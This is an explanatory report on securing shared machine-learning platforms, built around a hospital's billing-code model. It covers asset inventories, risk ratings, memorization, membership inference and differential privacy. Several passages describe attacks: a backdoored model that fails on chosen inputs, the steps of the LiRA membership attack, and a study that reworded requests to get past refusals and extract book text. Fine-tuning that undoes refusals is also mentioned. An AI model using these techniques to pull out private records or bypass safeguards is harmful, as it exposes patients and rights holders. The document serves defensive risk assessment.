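# Protecting training data, model weights and predictions differently in shared machine-learning infrastructure

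## What a shared machine-learning platform holds and who can reach it

A shared machine-learning platform is a pool of machines, storage and software on which several customers, teams or applications train and run models. Each customer, team or application is a tenant and should not see other tenants' data. The operator runs the machines and administers the software. It is often a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon Web Services (AWS), and sometimes the central computing group of a bank or university. The main reason for sharing is to save money. Computing power is usually the largest cost of training and running models, according to Microsoft's *Architectural approaches for AI and machine learning in multitenant solutions*, and a single tenant often cannot keep the hardware busy.

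A shared machine-learning platform holds four main kinds of asset. Raw inputs are data as they arrive, either source records meant for training or requests to a deployed model. A training set contains the cleaned, labeled and combined records a model learns from. Model weights are the learned numbers that, with the model's code, are enough to run it. A prediction is whatever the model returns, whether text, a label, a score or a probability. Copies of all four end up in caches, logs and temporary folders, so a protection plan has to cover those too.

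### The path of one record

A hospital might want a model to suggest billing codes for discharge notes. It shares a platform with other hospitals and starts from a base model, a general language model that another company trained.

A patient's note starts in the hospital's record system. Uploading it creates a second copy in the platform's file storage. Staff then remove the patient's name, attach the correct codes and combine the note with thousands of others, which creates a third copy in the training set. The uploaded copy usually stays in file storage. In *AI Data Security* (2025), NSA, CISA, the FBI and partner agencies advise organizations to sign original data cryptographically and to store a lasting alteration, such as a cropped image, as a new entry. This helps investigators trace tampering, but it also means that the original note, including the patient's name, remains alongside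 the cleaned one until somebody deletes it.

Training makes more copies of the data and the model. AWS's *SageMaker AI environment variables and the default paths for training storage locations* describes where a job on SageMaker, Amazon's training and hosting service, puts its files. The job copies the training set from storage to a directory on the training machine. As it runs, it saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the half-trained model. The service sends these to storage so that an interrupted job can resume by reading the checkpoints and the training set again. The job also has a scratch directory, which the service never uploads.

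When the job ends, the service compresses and uploads the final model. It separately uploads any other files the training script saved, which can include losses, weights, the outputs of intermediate layers and gradients (the corrections to the weights that the training program computes from the records). These files are easy to forget because serving the model doesn't require them, and some of their contents are derived directly from the notes.

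The note now exists as text only in the earlier copies. The final weights may still hold parts of it through memorization, in which a model stores specific training records rather than general patterns.

To serve a model, the platform copies the weights from storage to the machines that answer requests. For base models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, AWS makes a full copy of the model provider's training and serving software in accounts the provider cannot enter, according to AWS's *Data protection*.

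Months later, a billing clerk sends the deployed model a new note about the same patient. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes numbers called keys and values for each one, which it uses as it reads the rest of the text and writes its answer. The KV cache keeps these numbers so that the model need not recompute them when a later request starts with exactly the same text. OpenAI stores only the numbers in this cache, not the tokens, but the numbers still derive from the patient's note. OpenAI may also hold the request and the answer in abuse-monitoring logs, by default for up to 30 days, and in application state, meaning the saved conversations and files that some features need.

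The prediction, a billing code with a score, goes back to the clerk and into the hospital's accounts. Often another copy goes into a log. AWS's *Data capture* describes a SageMaker feature that writes requests and predictions to storage for debugging, monitoring and further training. AWS also recommends turning on Bedrock's invocation logging, which collects model inputs and outputs, and Microsoft lets customers turn stored requests and answers into datasets for tuning. Text the clerk typed in March may therefore be in a training set by June, while the hospital's staff believe they have already cleaned that set.

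### What each party must read and write

A model can answer only if the program that runs it has full access to the request, the weights and the prediction. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by a security company and the developer of the Claude models, considers the obvious way out, homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting them. It judges the technique too immature for the scale and speed that serving requires. The program therefore has to see everything, but the people around it do not. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* and NVIDIA's *Primary Roles*, from the chipmaker's design for running one company's model on another's premises, assign rights to each party in detail. Applied to the hospital, the division looks roughly like this:

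| Party | Must read | Must write | Has no need to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant (the hospital) | Its own records, predictions and logs | Records, labels, retention rules | Other tenants' data, the base model's weights |
| Owner of the base model | Its own weights and code | Weights, serving code, rules for who may run them | Tenants' records, requests, predictions, platform logs |
| Operator | Machine health and usage | Machine, network and storage settings | Unencrypted weights, keys, the memory of tenants' programs |
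| End user (the clerk) | Predictions on the clerk's own requests | Requests | Weights, training records, other users' requests |

Programs need access limits too. Scale AI, which sells AI data and software, tells customers to give a training job read-only access to its input data and pretrained weights, and write access to outputs, checkpoints and logs. This prevents a faulty job from overwriting its training data.

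Tuning makes it less clear who owns a model. If the hospital adapts the base model to its own notes, Pattern Labs and Anthropic would in some cases count the hospital as the model owner, even though another company supplied most of the weights.

The limits in the operator's row are the hardest to enforce. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, acknowledges in its *Security Model* that in a conventional deployment the company supplying the machines can read anything in their memory. Operators also read some content to catch misuse. Microsoft lets authorized employees look up prompts and answers that its monitoring has flagged, by request number and with a manager's approval. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps requests and answers for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successors for possible human review by its own staff, and blocks customers who refuse unless they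 have an exemption. Anthropic does not receive the content.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing a monitoring system that sends it a narrow safety signal without exposing prompts and responses. OpenAI now lists the system among its retention options for customers who set up storage they control. The rules vary so much that a tenant has to check what the operator may read for each model.

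### Three ways to divide models among tenants

How far the hospital's note can travel depends on who else uses the model that learned from it. Microsoft's guidance sets out three arrangements.

A tenant-specific model trained on the hospital's notes serves only the hospital. Microsoft recommends this approach when the data are sensitive or when what a model learns from one tenant's data does not apply to another's. Separate models cost more because the computing power and storage needed for training tend to grow with the number of tenants.

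With a shared model, every tenant sends requests to the same weights. If the operator bought or downloaded the model ready-trained, it need not contain any of the tenants' records. If the operator trained it on all the tenants' records, the weights used to serve one hospital may contain pieces of another hospital's notes. Microsoft tells operators in that position to obtain the tenants' agreement, remove identifying information and decide what to do if a tenant objects, for instance by leaving its data out. The operator needs to decide this before training, because one tenant's rows can't simply be deleted from trained weights. Training on pooled records can also make the model less accurate if the tenants' data differ substantially.

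With a tuned shared model, the operator adjusts one pretrained base model for each tenant using that tenant's data, often by adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Microsoft advises treating a model as about as sensitive as its training data. By that rule, the hospital's adapter needs about as much protection as the notes it was trained on, while the base model can serve every tenant because it was not trained on those notes.

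### What can go wrong with each asset

Security engineers commonly sort harm under three headings. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, a US government standard, takes confidentiality to mean preserving authorized limits on access and disclosure, and integrity to mean guarding against improper modification or destruction. A loss of availability, in the wording that InterPARES Trust's *NIST FIPS 199 2004* reproduces from the same standard, is a disruption of access to information or of its use. In the hospital's case:

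| Asset | Loss of confidentiality | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Another tenant reads the uploaded note | Someone changes a diagnosis before cleaning | An outage stops clerks from sending requests |
| Training set | One leaked file exposes thousands of patients | Someone relabels notes so that the model learns a wrong code | Someone deletes the set and the hospital cannot retrain |
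| Model weights | A thief copies the file and runs the model elsewhere | Someone substitutes weights that fail on chosen inputs | The serving machines cannot load the file |
| Prediction | A billing code reveals a patient's illness | Someone alters the code on its way to the accounts | Another tenant's heavy load delays the answer |

Damage to integrity can be much harder to notice than an outage. *Security & Privacy*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine-learning systems, describes a hypothetical image model that an attacker has altered and uploaded to a public repository. The model performs normally on clean test data but fails to detect pedestrians wearing certain patterns. Corrupted training data can have the same effect, because a model learns its decision rules from that data.

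NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies recommend that an AI system's output generally carry the same classification as its input. Together with Microsoft's rule about models, this is a sound starting point for confidentiality, but assets with the same classification can still need different controls. Only programs need to open the weights file, so a platform can block people from reading it. The same control would make predictions useless, because somebody has to read them.

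### The attackers

Another tenant has a legitimate account and runs its own code, perhaps on the same machine as the hospital's. Users of Kubernetes, open-source software that distributes programs across a cluster of machines, often describe sharing among tenants who do not trust each other as "hard" multi-tenancy, as distinct from "soft" multi-tenancy. A hostile tenant can try to break through the isolation boundary, the mechanism that keeps its programs from others' data. It can also watch a side channel, where timing, size or resource use leaks information without the tenant reading the data directly. A tenant can also do harm unintentionally if its training jobs use capacity that a smaller tenant needs.

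An outside user of the model cannot access the machines, only send requests and read the responses. That may be enough to extract memorized text or to attempt membership inference, which is working out whether a particular record was in the training set. Data can sometimes leak without an attacker. *Security & Privacy* describes a language model that has memorized snippets of medical conversations and reveals them to an ordinary user of a public chatbot.

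Insiders at the operator start with much more direct access to the data. NVIDIA's list includes the teams that run the cluster, the host machines, storage, the network and customer support. They might read a running program's memory, copy weights off a disk, take keys from an ordinary secret store or attach a debugging tool.

Someone with physical access can remove a drive, plug in a device or tamper with the hardware. A well-known example from outside machine learning is the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010. It sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, which had no outside network connection, and apparently got in on an infected USB device.

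NVIDIA's design is meant to stop the insiders. It explicitly does not cover physical attacks, side channels or a malicious program image from the model provider, so a tenant that doesn't trust its model provider has another attacker to consider.

### The basic mechanisms

Containers, virtual machines and GPU partitions isolate tenants from one another to different degrees. A container packages an application with the software it needs and runs it on the host's operating system (NIST, 2017). Containers on the same machine share the kernel, the core of that operating system.

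A virtual machine has its own operating system. According to the documentation for OKD, a distribution of Kubernetes, a program called a hypervisor isolates each virtual machine from the others on the same hardware.

GPU partitioning divides a single graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in machine learning. NVIDIA's version lets one chip act as up to seven, each with its own processors and its own path through cache and memory.

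Encryption at rest makes stored files unreadable without a key. With a managed key, a key service holds the key and decrypts files for callers that its rules allow. Microsoft encrypts stored customer data with its own keys by default and lets customers manage a key themselves. It encrypts a tuned model at rest only while the model is not deployed, so the weights of a deployed model lack this protection.

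A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected area designed to prevent the machine's administrator from reading its contents, even through the operating system's kernel. The hardware also disables debugging features inside it.

Attestation lets an outsider check such an environment before trusting it with secrets. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the hardware signs a report of the code and configuration it has loaded, using keys that the manufacturer embedded in the chip. IETF's *RFC 9334*, an internet standards document, calls the machine the attester and its report the evidence. A verifier appraises the evidence, and the relying party, here the hospital or the owner of the base model, uses the result to decide whether to send anything.

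## Listing the assets and rating each one

Separate virtual machines, managed keys and trusted execution environments all cost money and add work, so the hospital has to list its assets and decide which ones need them. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires organizations that build AI systems, run them or control their data to keep a full inventory of assets, including how they depend on one another. It also requires developers to give confidential training data and weights proportionate protection. Judging what is proportionate requires knowing where the copies are and how much harm a leak of each copy would do.

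### Building the inventory

An inventory works better when it follows one record through the platform, as with the discharge note, and has a row for every stop. An inventory that starts from a list of servers tends to miss copies.

1. List the raw inputs, training sets, model weights and predictions. Give each version its own row, because last year's adapter may have learned from notes that the hospital has since deleted.
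2. Add the copies derived from each. A training set leads to test sets, gradients and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text so that software can find similar ones). Weights lead to checkpoints and to the copies loaded on servers. Requests lead to KV caches and logs. Any of these may also be in a backup.
3. Record where each item came from and compute its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
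4. For every row, fill in the owner, size, readers, writers, lifetime, harm if someone reads it, harm if someone alters it, and whether anyone can remedy a leak.
5. Compare the list with what is actually in storage and running on the machines. Repeat this whenever somebody adds a model, a log or a supplier.

The third step can use existing fields. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), a group of national cybersecurity agencies, describes a software bill of materials for AI, a structured list of a system's components. The dataset fields include its hash, its origin, how sensitive its contents are and any dataset it derives from. The model fields include a hash of the weights file and the model's lineage, such as its base model. The list is voluntary and has no field for how long a copy lasts or how much harm its loss would do, so the hospital has to add those.

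NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, gives data inventories the highest of three priority levels for securing AI systems. It suggests recording the terms attached to the data, such as consent, and any changes that a training program makes in memory without saving a new file. It also warns that AI features inside purchased software can be hard to spot. If the supplier of the hospital's record system adds automatic summaries, notes may start going to a model that the hospital hasn't listed.

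Some of the fields in the fourth step are easy to fill in wrongly. The entries for readers and writers should include programs as well as people. Lifetime should run until the last copy is gone, so a log with a 30-day limit lasts a year if the hospital backs it up and keeps backups that long.

Assets that otherwise look alike often differ in whether anyone can remedy a leak. A patient can't replace a leaked diagnosis the way an administrator can replace a stolen password in minutes. A company whose weights are stolen can train a better model, but the thief can still use the stolen one.

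### How programs read and write each asset

Microsoft notes that training is often a batch process that makes many calls to the data store. Only a few jobs read the training set, but each one reads all of it, usually several times. The hospital can therefore give access to a few named jobs and withdraw it when they finish. But anyone who takes over one of those jobs gets every record. ETSI limits where this can happen by requiring developers to keep non-public training data only in the training and development environments.

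A training job writes the final weights once, and then every server that answers requests loads them. If twenty servers each hold the whole model, there are twenty complete copies in memory besides the one in storage. Legitimate writes to the weights file are so rare that an unexpected one is a good warning sign. The file also stays the same between releases, so each server can check its hash before loading it.

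Each request is small, and the model needs the clerk's note only for the seconds it takes to answer. Microsoft describes serving as sensitive to delay in a way that batch training often isn't. It is reasonable to have a manager approve each training job, but approving each request would make the service too slow to be useful. Every clerk can also write requests, so the platform can't assume that a request's contents are harmless.

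A model produces predictions constantly, and they spread widely. Suppose the hospital sends 500 notes a day, and the billing code predicted for each note goes to the clerk's screen, the accounts and a log. That makes 182,500 predictions and 547,500 copies a year, while the hospital might replace its adapter only four times. Many of the copies end up in systems that the platform's operator doesn't run, where the operator's access rules no longer apply.

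How well a control protects an asset depends on how the asset is stored and used. The Atlantic Council (2025), a US think tank, suggests asking whether data are at rest, in motion or in processing. A training set is mostly at rest between jobs, so encrypting stored files protects it fairly well. The weights of a busy model are in memory all day, where encryption at rest doesn't protect them. A request is nearly always in motion or in processing, unless somebody logs it.

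### Working out the sizes

A language model's weights are made up of individual numbers called parameters. If a model has 70 billion parameters stored at 2 bytes each, its weights take up 140 GB.

The hospital's adapter is far smaller. The model has 80 layers, each with a query matrix and a value matrix that transform the 8,192 numbers representing a token. In a common adapter design, the hospital leaves both matrices unchanged and trains a pair of thin matrices for each. The program adds the product of each pair to the original matrix. The two matrices in a pair share an inner dimension, called the rank, which is 16 here.

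The query matrix has 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, so its pair of thin matrices has 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 parameters. The value matrix has only 1,024 outputs, because the model has 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) of 128 numbers each. Its pair has 16 × (8,192 + 1,024) = 147,456 parameters. The two pairs have 409,600 parameters per layer and about 33 million over 80 layers, or 66 MB at 2 bytes each.

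In the KV cache, each of the 80 layers stores a key and a value for each of the 8 heads, and each key or value contains 128 numbers. One token therefore adds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 numbers. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, that is about 328 kB for a token that takes up roughly 4 bytes as text.

| Item | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's weights | 70 billion × 2 bytes | 140 GB |
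| Hospital's adapter | 33 million × 2 bytes | 66 MB |
| Training set of 100,000 notes | 100,000 × 16 kB | 1.6 GB |
| Text of one 4,000-token request | 4,000 × 4 bytes | 16 kB |
| KV cache of that request | 4,000 × 328 kB | 1.3 GB |
| One billing code with a score | A few characters and a number | Under 100 bytes |

The cache of one long request is about 80,000 times the size of its text, and nearly as large as the text of the whole training set. Size is a poor guide to how sensitive the cache is, because the program computed all of it from one note and the weights. But size does affect where copies go. Fifty such requests at once leave about 66 GB of cache, so the operator may want to move some of it from GPU memory to main memory or disk. Each of those places needs its own row in the inventory.

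Checkpoints can be larger than the finished model. If a company trains all 70 billion parameters with Adam, a widely used training method, each checkpoint may hold a 32-bit copy of every weight and two 32-bit running averages for each one. That is 12 bytes per parameter, or 840 GB. A checkpoint for the hospital's adapter would take about 390 MB by the same calculation.

An asset's size also affects how easily it can be stolen. An egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a protected network in a given time, can slow down someone copying 140 GB, but it gives much less protection to a 66 MB adapter and almost none to a single note.

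### Why one label per asset is too coarse

NIST's categorization standard for federal information rates confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, whereas many organizations would give each asset a single label, such as "public" or "confidential". Each property is rated low, moderate or high, depending on whether losing it would cause limited, serious, or severe or catastrophic harm. In NIST's example of a public web server, recounted by the vendor Knox Systems, confidentiality doesn't apply because the information is meant for everyone, but integrity and availability both rate moderate.

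Openly published weights don't need to be kept secret, because anyone can download them. But the operator's copy still needs protection from tampering, because every tenant who uses it would get the altered model. If the weights have only one label, staff might never check the file's hash when that label is "public", or might pay for unnecessary encryption and strict read restrictions when it is "high".

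Some assets need more protection against disclosure than against tampering. A debugging log full of patients' notes would do great harm if it leaked, but changing a line in it may do little harm, as long as nobody uses the log as evidence or training data.

### Ratings for the hospital

NIST expects AI systems to need new classifications, but its draft doesn't supply a finished set. The following ratings are a reasonable start for the hospital. Weights have three rows because a private base model, a published base model and an adapter need different treatment.

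| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Can anyone remedy a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | High | Moderate | Moderate | No |
| Training set | High | High | Low | No |
| Weights: private base model | High | High | Moderate | Partly |
| Weights: published base model | Not applicable | High | Moderate | Not applicable |
| Weights: hospital's adapter | High | High | Moderate | Partly |
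| Prediction | High | Moderate | Moderate | No |

**Confidentiality.** A raw note names a patient and describes an illness. Staff have removed the names from the training set, but a rare diagnosis and a date may still identify someone, and one leak would expose 100,000 notes. A private base model rates high because a thief could run it elsewhere without paying its owner. The adapter rates high under Microsoft's rule that a model is about as sensitive as its training data, though the risk depends on how much of the notes an attacker can recover from it. Predictions initially get the same rating as the requests that produced them. The hospital could lower that rating for billing codes stored without any link to a patient.

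**Integrity.** An error in one request or prediction affects one patient's bill, and staff can correct it from the original note. Predictions would need a higher rating if a program acted on them unchecked, for example by setting a drug dose. Errors in the training set or the adapter can repeat in every later bill. The training set is harder to check than the adapter, because a hash taken after someone has relabeled the notes will match the bad labels. Altered base weights could affect every hospital on the platform.

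**Availability.** Clerks can assign codes by hand for a day or two, though a backlog will grow, so everything needed to answer a live request rates moderate. The training set rates low because retraining can usually wait while staff restore a backup. If the hospital had no backup and had paid experts to label the notes, its rating should be higher.

The assets differ in how far their owners can remedy a leak. Nobody can make a leaked diagnosis secret again, whether it came from a raw note, a training set or a prediction. The owner of a private base model can release a better one, which reduces the value of a stolen copy over time. The hospital can retrain its adapter without certain notes, but this doesn't stop a thief from extracting those notes from a stolen copy of the old adapter.

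Confidentiality is rated high in five of the six rows, so the hospital also has to look at the access patterns when deciding where to spend money.

Ratings also change as copies accumulate. At 500 notes a day, a log that keeps every request for a year holds 182,500 notes, more than the training set. The log's confidentiality rating should be at least as high as the training set's, even though each request is small. If the hospital uses the log for tuning, its integrity rating has to rise too. NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies advise holding new data and user feedback that go into a model to the same security standards as training data.

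### Code, credentials and other assets

The inventory needs rows for more than the four main kinds of asset. NIST lists models, programming interfaces, keys, agents (AI programs that take actions), data, and their connections and permissions. NIST wrote this list for AI tools used in cyber defense, but it also fits the hospital's platform.

A credential, such as a password or access key, may be only a few dozen bytes long, but it should get the same rating as the highest-rated asset it opens. A thief who has it may not need to break any isolation boundary. The hospital can cancel a stolen credential, although that doesn't bring back files the thief has already copied.

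Serving code needs a high integrity rating even when it is public, because altered code can send requests elsewhere or change predictions while the weights stay intact. Changes to system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, can also alter predictions, and ETSI recommends logging them. Test sets need protection from the hospital's own training jobs as well as from outsiders, because a model trained on the test notes will get a score that overstates its performance on new ones.

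### Research know-how compared with weights

Another valuable asset is the base model owner's knowledge of how to build such models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at the research organization RAND, examines how to protect techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These range from a tuning trick that fits in a few sentences to a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code.

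Weights are files in known places, so an earlier RAND report on securing them could simply require, at the second of its five security levels, that they be kept only on servers, never on laptops. Know-how has no equivalent rule because the same training recipe may be in code, in internal documents and in the memories of the people who wrote it, and someone could steal it from any of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore don't assign particular controls to particular types of know-how.

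They do identify characteristics that can serve as extra columns in an inventory:

- how large or complex the idea is
- how many people need it
- where it is recorded or remembered
- whether outsiders can infer it from the model's behavior
- how easily it transfers to other models
- how long it will stay valuable

Know-how is harder to protect because it is small. Participants in RAND's workshop said that some of the field's most important ideas, such as the attention mechanism behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call, and an egress limit can't prevent that. RAND's report instead most emphasizes compartmentalization, dividing know-how so that few people or systems hold all of it.

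The harm from theft differs too. Someone who steals weights can run the model immediately, given suitable machines, while someone who steals a training method still needs computing power, data and engineers but can use the method for several generations of models. An organization may therefore protect the two at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4, against most operations by leading state hackers, and its know-how at level 2, against professional but opportunistic attackers.

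Know-how and weights aren't fully separate, because weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. RAND's levels for know-how therefore build on suitable protection for the weights. The levels come from the judgments of 20 experts and a targeted literature review rather than from measured thefts. The experts disagreed about how worthwhile expensive physical measures are.

The operator of a shared platform can access only the know-how that customers upload, mainly training scripts, configuration files and experiment logs. These belong in the inventory next to the weights they produced. The owner of the base model has to protect the rest through its own staff rules, because platform settings can't control what its researchers say at a conference.

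## How much training data can be recovered from a model

The hospital's adapter got a high confidentiality rating because Microsoft advises treating a model as about as sensitive as its training data. Microsoft gives this advice in one sentence and cites no measurements. The rule lets staff conveniently copy a rating from one row of the inventory to the next, but it doesn't account for a model's size or how it was trained. Researchers have measured how much training data language models store and how much of it an attacker can recover. Their results support the rule for the adapter but much less for a large base model.

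### What counts as memorization

A model that writes "diabetes" after "takes metformin for" may only have learned a fact that appears in thousands of notes. If it completes a rare surname with the right date of birth, it has stored something about one patient. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two by comparing the trained model with a reference model that knows the general patterns of such text:

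bits memorized = log₂(probability of the text under the trained model ÷ its probability under the reference model)

Suppose the reference model gives the correct date of birth a probability of 1 in 32,768, so that identifying the date takes 15 bits. If the trained model gives it a probability of 1 in 2, identifying it takes only 1 bit, and the trained model has memorized the other 14. If the trained model needs more bits than the reference model, memorization counts as zero.

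Morris and colleagues measured the most a model can store by training models on random data, which has no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. Recording one choice takes 11 bits, so a sequence contains 704 bits, and a model can predict it only by having stored it. The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Models with enough capacity memorized small training sets completely. As the sets grew, the amount stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

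The figure varies between models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives about 0.8 bits per parameter for a different family of transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

### What a 70-billion-parameter model could store

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the capacity of the hospital's base model is:

70 billion × 3.6 bits = 252 billion bits = 31.5 GB

If the model's owner trained it on 60 TB of text, or about 15 trillion tokens, that is roughly 0.05% of the training set. At 0.8 bits per parameter, the model would store 7 GB. The calculation extrapolates from models at least 3,500 times smaller, and it compares stored information with the size of uncompressed files. If the text could be compressed to a tenth of its size, the 0.05% would become 0.5%.

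Even 0.05% doesn't protect any particular record, because training doesn't divide the model's capacity evenly among records. A model could store a few records in full and almost nothing about most of the others. The 31.5 GB would hold nearly two million 16 kB notes word for word.

Records that appear several times in the training data are more likely to be among the few that can be recovered. Each time the training program processes a text, it adjusts the weights to make that text more probable, so the effects of several copies add up. Morris and colleagues removed every duplicate from the real text they used, so their averages don't cover this case. Doctors often paste earlier notes into new ones, so the history of a patient with a long illness may appear ten times in the hospital's training set.

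A small fine-tuning set is riskier because there is more capacity per record. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, ran the random-token test on adapters built from pairs of thin matrices, the same design as the hospital's. After long training on a small base model, the adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter. The lowest figure was for adapters that changed only the attention layers, which contain the query and value matrices the hospital adapts.

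| | Base model | Hospital's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 60 TB | 1.6 GB |
| Capacity | 31.5 GB | 8.3 MB |
| Capacity as a share of the text | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Capacity per 16 kB of text | 8 bytes | 83 bytes |

The adapter has about ten times as much capacity per note, and 83 bytes is enough for a rare diagnosis and an admission date. The true figure may be lower, because an attention-only adapter trained for less time on a larger base model reached 0.53 bits per parameter, which would give about 22 bytes per note.

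Tan and colleagues also planted secret numbers in the answers of a training task. With supervised training, which shows the model the correct answers, the model stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% of it in eight-digit ones. With reinforcement learning, which only rewards answers the model produces itself, it stored none, because it rarely or never produced the secrets. The hospital uses supervised training, and the answers in its training data are billing codes, which can themselves reveal an illness.

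An adapter at least limits how much training data can be recovered. If the hospital tuned all 70 billion parameters instead, their capacity to store data would be about 20 times the size of its notes.

### Testing whether a record was in the training set

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. Someone with a copy of a patient's note, for example, might want to know whether a hospital trained on it. If the training set came entirely from an HIV clinic, a yes would suggest that the patient had attended that clinic.

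The simplest attack looks at the model's loss on the note, a number that is low when the model predicts the text well. If the loss is below a cutoff, the attacker guesses that the note was in the training set. But a routine note is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it. LiRA, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, allows for this by working out what loss is normal for that particular note:

1. The attacker collects a pool of records like those in the training set and adds the note.
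2. The attacker trains many reference models of the same design, each on a random half of the pool. About half of them see the note.
3. The attacker computes each reference model's loss on the note and fits one bell curve to the models that saw it and another to those that didn't.
4. The attacker computes the target model's loss on the note and compares the heights of the two curves at that value.

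likelihood ratio = p(loss | note in the training set) ÷ p(loss | note not in the training set)

Suppose the losses average 2.0 for models trained on the note and 2.4 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.1, the likelihood ratio is about 55, which is strong evidence that the hospital trained the model on the note. The attacker would learn nothing from a ratio of 1.

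Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to run this attack. Each model had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters and was trained on up to 50 million web texts. Most attacks used 128 reference models. The researchers measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack scores a random member of the training set above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

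For models trained once on the usual amount of data for their size, about 20 tokens per parameter, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, which is better than chance but not impressive for an attack that takes so much computation. Repetition made the attack more successful, raising the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes through the same data. Longer texts, and texts the model read late in training, were often easier to identify.

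Morris and colleagues tested the simpler loss cutoff and found that it works less well as the training set grows relative to the model. They predict that it does no better than chance on an average record once there are 100 or more training tokens per parameter, as there are for current language models. The hospital's 100,000 notes of about 4,000 tokens come to 12 tokens per adapter parameter, and the training job probably reads them several times. The prediction is for whole models and doesn't transfer exactly to adapters, but this adapter is clearly on the riskier side. Reference adapters also take far less compute to train than reference base models, and another hospital on the platform may have suitable notes to train them on.

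A successful membership attack reveals that a text was in the training set, but the attacker may still be unable to extract it. In one test by Hayes and colleagues, 713 of the 1,000 texts that the LiRA attack ranked as most likely to be members were in the training set. The easiest of those 713 to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The hospital therefore has to test for membership and extraction attacks separately.

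### Getting text back out

Extraction is the more serious attack for patients, because it can recover text the attacker never had. The usual test takes 100 tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. The results need to be compared with results on unseen text. When Morris and colleagues used large training sets without duplicates, they could "extract" unseen test texts almost as often as training texts, because the remaining matches were good guesses rather than memorization.

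In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether the safeguards on commercial models prevent extraction. In August and September 2025 they gave four models the opening words of well-known books and repeatedly asked for more. Two models complied immediately. For the other two, the researchers had to try many altered versions of the first request. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost word for word.

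Researchers recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed, so these figures don't rank the models. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the researchers had mainly picked books that another model was known to have memorized. Famous books are also likely to appear many times in web data. It is therefore possible to extract long passages, but these results are a poor guide to the risk for a note that appears once in the training data.

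GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low figure reflects its safeguards as well as how much it had stored. Someone who steals a weights file avoids the provider's output filters, can read exact probabilities and can make unlimited attempts. Ahmed and colleagues describe earlier work that reproduced the whole book almost word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights anyone can download. Returning fewer scores to users makes some attacks through the service harder, but it doesn't help once the file is stolen. The hospital should therefore rate the adapter by what someone could extract without any safeguards.

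Tenants who can fine-tune a shared base model may also bypass its refusals. According to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), fine-tuning can restore word-for-word recall of books in models that refuse direct requests for long excerpts.

### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one protected unit, and for any set S of possible results,

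Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much the two probabilities can differ, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions. If both were zero, the model could learn nothing from the record. At ε = 2, including the record makes any result at most 7.4 times as likely, apart from δ. An attacker who starts with even odds on whether the record was in the training set can become at most 88% sure. At ε = 8 the limit is 99.97%, so the guarantee is very weak.

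The usual method for limiting how much training data can be recovered is to compute a separate gradient for each example, shrink any that exceed a fixed size, and add random noise to the total. Shrinking the gradients caps each example's influence on the model, and the noise hides the influence that remains.

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, this way from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so the guarantee is weaker for longer documents. A 4,000-token discharge note would span at least four sequences, and epsilon adds up across them, so the guarantee for the whole note would be no stronger than ε = 8. Repeated sequences also count separately, and Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times. The hospital should make the patient the protected unit, so that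 the guarantee covers all of a patient's notes together.

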